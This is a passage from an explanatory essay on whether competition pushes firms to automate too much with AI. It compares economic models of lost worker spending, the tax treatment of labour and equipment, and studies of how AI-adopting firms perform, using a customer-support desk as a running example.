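A temporary transfer could get the region past the tipping point. Suppose only 40 firms still have full teams, so rebuilding a team would lose a firm $10,000 a year. A regulator could charge each of the 60 automated firms $8,000 and give each of the other 40 firms $12,000. Having a team would then be worth $20,000 more, enough to make rebuilding profitable. Once more than 60 firms have teams, the transfer can end. The transfer uses no public money, and Banerjee and Wang point out that carmakers already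 pay one another under similar rules. Tesla sold $6.5 billion of regulatory credits to other carmakers between 2023 and 2025.

The example leaves out the cost of recruiting and training people to rebuild a team. If that cost is high and few teams remain, the best policy in the model is to let automation continue.

The transfer can be temporary only if both outcomes are stable. In this example, with the other numbers unchanged, that requires automation to remove between 47% and 52% of each team. Below 47%, all firms keep their teams. Above 52%, a firm does better by automating even when every other firm has a full team, so all firms automate unless the transfer continues indefinitely. If AI alone becomes as good as the team for the same fees, the team's extra margin disappears and firms do better by automating however busy the market is.

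The range also shrinks if displaced workers quickly find other jobs and keep spending locally. For a support contractor with clients across the country, the effect would be tiny, because hardly any of its revenue comes from wages earned in its own region.

### When holding back never pays

*The AI Layoff Trap* also starts from the spending that displaced workers can no longer afford, but its model has only one outcome. A firm that automates a task gets the whole saving, while the lost sales are spread across every firm in the industry. It keeps automating until

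cost of fitting AI into the next task = saving per task − (industry's lost sales per task ÷ number of firms)

With the paper's illustrative numbers, scaled up to dollars, a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does, so a firm saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales for each automated task. Fitting AI into the work costs almost nothing for the easiest task and $100 for the hardest.

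| Firms in the industry | Lost sales each firm bears per task it automates | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35% |
| 2 | $17.50 | 53% |
| 7 | $5 | 65% |
| Very many | almost nothing | 70% |

The firms' combined profit would be highest if they all stopped automating at 35%. But each firm earns more by going further, whatever the others do, so neither an agreement to hold back nor any gain from a temporary transfer would last. The paper proposes taxing each automated task by the amount of sales that automating it costs other firms, which is $30 in an industry of seven firms. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change the rate of automation, because neither affects whether the next task is worth automating.

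In this model, a firm that holds back on automation loses as many sales as its competitors but misses out on the savings. In the argument about cheaper rivals, by contrast, such a firm closes because a competitor undercuts it.

The size of the problem depends on strong assumptions. In the example, workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, but few support workers buy support tickets. The paper replies that looking at a single industry understates the harm, because layoffs also reduce spending in every other industry. But total sales across the economy fall only if the money goes unspent, rather than just moving to owners, people in new jobs, or customers who now pay less for support. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the model's result would reverse and firms would automate too little. The paper accepts that too few workers have been displaced so far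 for the effect to be easy to detect.

Who owns the firms matters in both models. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the problem shrinks if owners spend their profits on the industry's products. In Banerjee and Wang's model, however, local ownership can widen the range in which firms get stuck, because AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms.

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) models a whole economy and finds that automation can lower or raise consumption, depending on the assumptions. Consumption falls if many low-skilled workers are exposed to automation, existing equipment becomes obsolete and few owners gain. It rises if the productivity gains are larger and owned by more households. A rough comparison with US data places the country near the boundary between these outcomes, but this is weak evidence about which one applies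 because Bayraktar chose several of the key numbers to illustrate the two scenarios.

### Other reasons firms may automate too much

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that technologists, managers and governments all favour automation. Technologists like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine in an existing process than to redesign the process, and easier to measure the result. Augmentation may also need a lot of training, and a firm that pays for the training can lose the workers to a competitor.

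Brynjolfsson thinks that using AI to automate existing work wastes its potential. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had free pottery and carts but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This is a good argument for inventing new things, but less clearly an argument for keeping people involved, because AI may produce some of those things alone.

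Brynjolfsson also worries that people whose work is no longer needed will lose the power to demand a share of the gains, and he calls an economy in that position the Turing Trap. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that this argument ignores the possibility of democratic control over the technology, and that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and "empirically undertested". Brynjolfsson concedes that the distinction can be tricky in practice. Partly for that reason, he prefers broad incentives, such as support for training and lower taxes on wages, to rules about particular technologies.

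Taxes are the easiest of these incentives to measure. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated effective tax rates on labour and on software and equipment.

| | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|
| Labour | 25.5–33.5% |
| Software and equipment, 2000 | about 20% |
| Software and equipment, 2010s | 10% |
| Software and equipment, after the 2017 reform | 5% |

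They calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Replacing the 2010s rates with these would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by about 4%. Overall welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption.

US law has since moved further in favour of equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), a 2025 law again lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, and the Tax Foundation, a think tank, notes that this provision is now permanent. A support desk that rents AI can already deduct the fees as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages, so it gains from the equipment rules only if they make data centres cheaper and the developer lowers its fees. Payroll taxes affect the desk's choice more directly because they apply to the worker but not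 to the AI.

Firms also ignore some of the hardship that displaced workers face. *The AI Layoff Trap* summarises work by Beraja and Zorzi (2025), which shows that automation can be inefficient when displaced workers can't borrow while they move to new work. A support worker who needs a year to retrain may have to cut back sharply on food or rent, even if the new job will pay well. The employer saves the worker's wage immediately and has no reason to take that hardship into account. Unlike the loss of shared demand, this problem could arise even with a single employer and no competition.

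### What slowing automation would cost

Cheaper production also benefits people, and a policy that blocks it removes those benefits. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, argues that higher taxes on machinery would lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation makes a similar reply to Acemoglu and his co-authors, who see self-checkout machines as displacing workers without adding much output. It says this view leaves out the useful things those workers could do instead.

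Consumers and new firms may lose the most from a tax on automation or from Banerjee and Wang's transfer. If a new contractor can resolve tickets for $2.90 each with no support staff, small shops that couldn't afford support before might start to buy it. A tax on automation would raise the price they pay. Under the transfer, the new firm might have to pay its established rivals for having kept their teams.

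The two demand models are poorly suited to weighing this objection. Banerjee and Wang assume that customers pay the same price for a given quality of service whether or not firms automate, so customers in their model can't gain from automation. In the basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap*, automation doesn't increase what firms produce. In a later version, AI can produce more than people, but the paper acknowledges that its welfare measure then understates consumers' gains.

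A well-targeted tax could avoid most of this cost. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if other taxes can't change, the best automation tax would stop firms from automating a task unless automation cut the task's cost by more than about 10%. The contractor above would then keep its staff, because AI alone saves only 9%, and its customers would pay at most 30 cents more per ticket. Firms would still adopt software that cut the cost of a password reset by 80%. They estimate that employment would rise by 1.1% under this tax.

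But a tax office would have to identify automated tasks, and firms would have good reason to dispute its decisions. L'Oréal's tool for sending discount codes could count as automation or augmentation, depending on how the office defined the task. Firms might also move the automated work abroad if only one country taxed it.

### Which adopters do better

If competition favours automation, automating firms should grow at the expense of firms that keep their workers. However, the available studies mostly compare firms that use AI with firms that don't.

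*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) cites Babina and co-authors (2024) among earlier studies in which firms that invested in AI grew, often through new products. It covers 13,331 listed firms worldwide from 2010 to 2025. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to find statements in earnings calls that a company was using or investing in AI, and counted the company as an adopter once it had made such statements two quarters in a row. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar firms that never adopted AI.

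| Adopters compared with similar firms, percentage points a year | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment growth | −0.3* | −0.7 |
| Revenue growth | −1.8 | +0.7* |
| Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6* |

(An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.)

Rice and Guerrini read the later figures as early signs that AI is replacing labour. But AI that assists workers could produce the same pattern if demand barely grew, and the study doesn't separate firms that use AI to assist workers from firms that use it to replace them. Some firms that adopted AI may also have been planning a reorganisation that would have slowed hiring anyway.

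The revenue figures show no clear sign that adopters were taking customers from other firms by the end of 2025. They also can't test the demand models, because if layoffs at some firms reduced sales at all firms, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not show the loss.

The best-known business case for augmentation in 2026 is the *Harvard Business Review* article *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, by De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer (2026). They predict that automation will bring quick savings but that augmentation will do better in the long run. They expect workers who fear replacement to resist AI, do careless work with it and eventually quit, leaving the company short of future managers.

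In a January 2026 survey of 1,294 desk workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, about 62% thought their employer mainly wanted AI to augment them, and 34% thought their employer wanted to automate work and cut costs. Among senior leaders, 81% thought the aim was augmentation, compared with 53% of staff without management duties. Workers who felt forced to use AI reported producing low-quality AI work at a 65% higher rate than those who felt encouraged.

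This supports the idea that workers' suspicions matter, but the survey has no data on companies' performance. Struggling companies may also be more likely both to push AI on their staff and to have unhappy workers.

Better morale may not be enough to close a cost gap, either. De Neve and colleagues cite research in which happy workers were about 13% more productive. If support workers checked drafts 13% faster, the cost of a ticket with a person would fall from $3.20 to $3.03, still more than the $2.90 for AI alone. Their argument applies most strongly to a company that automates some work and depends on the remaining staff for the rest. It is weaker for a new company that never had support workers, since it has none to demoralise.

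None of these studies follows new firms that are built around AI and have hardly any employees, although such firms would be the clearest test of the argument about cheaper rivals. The small firms in Ramp's data that spent heavily on AI come closest, and they were adding staff.

The payments company Block is a less direct test. In February 2026 it cut more than 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But Block kept the customers, brand and software that its larger workforce had helped to build, so its success would not show that a new company could have built the same business without those people.
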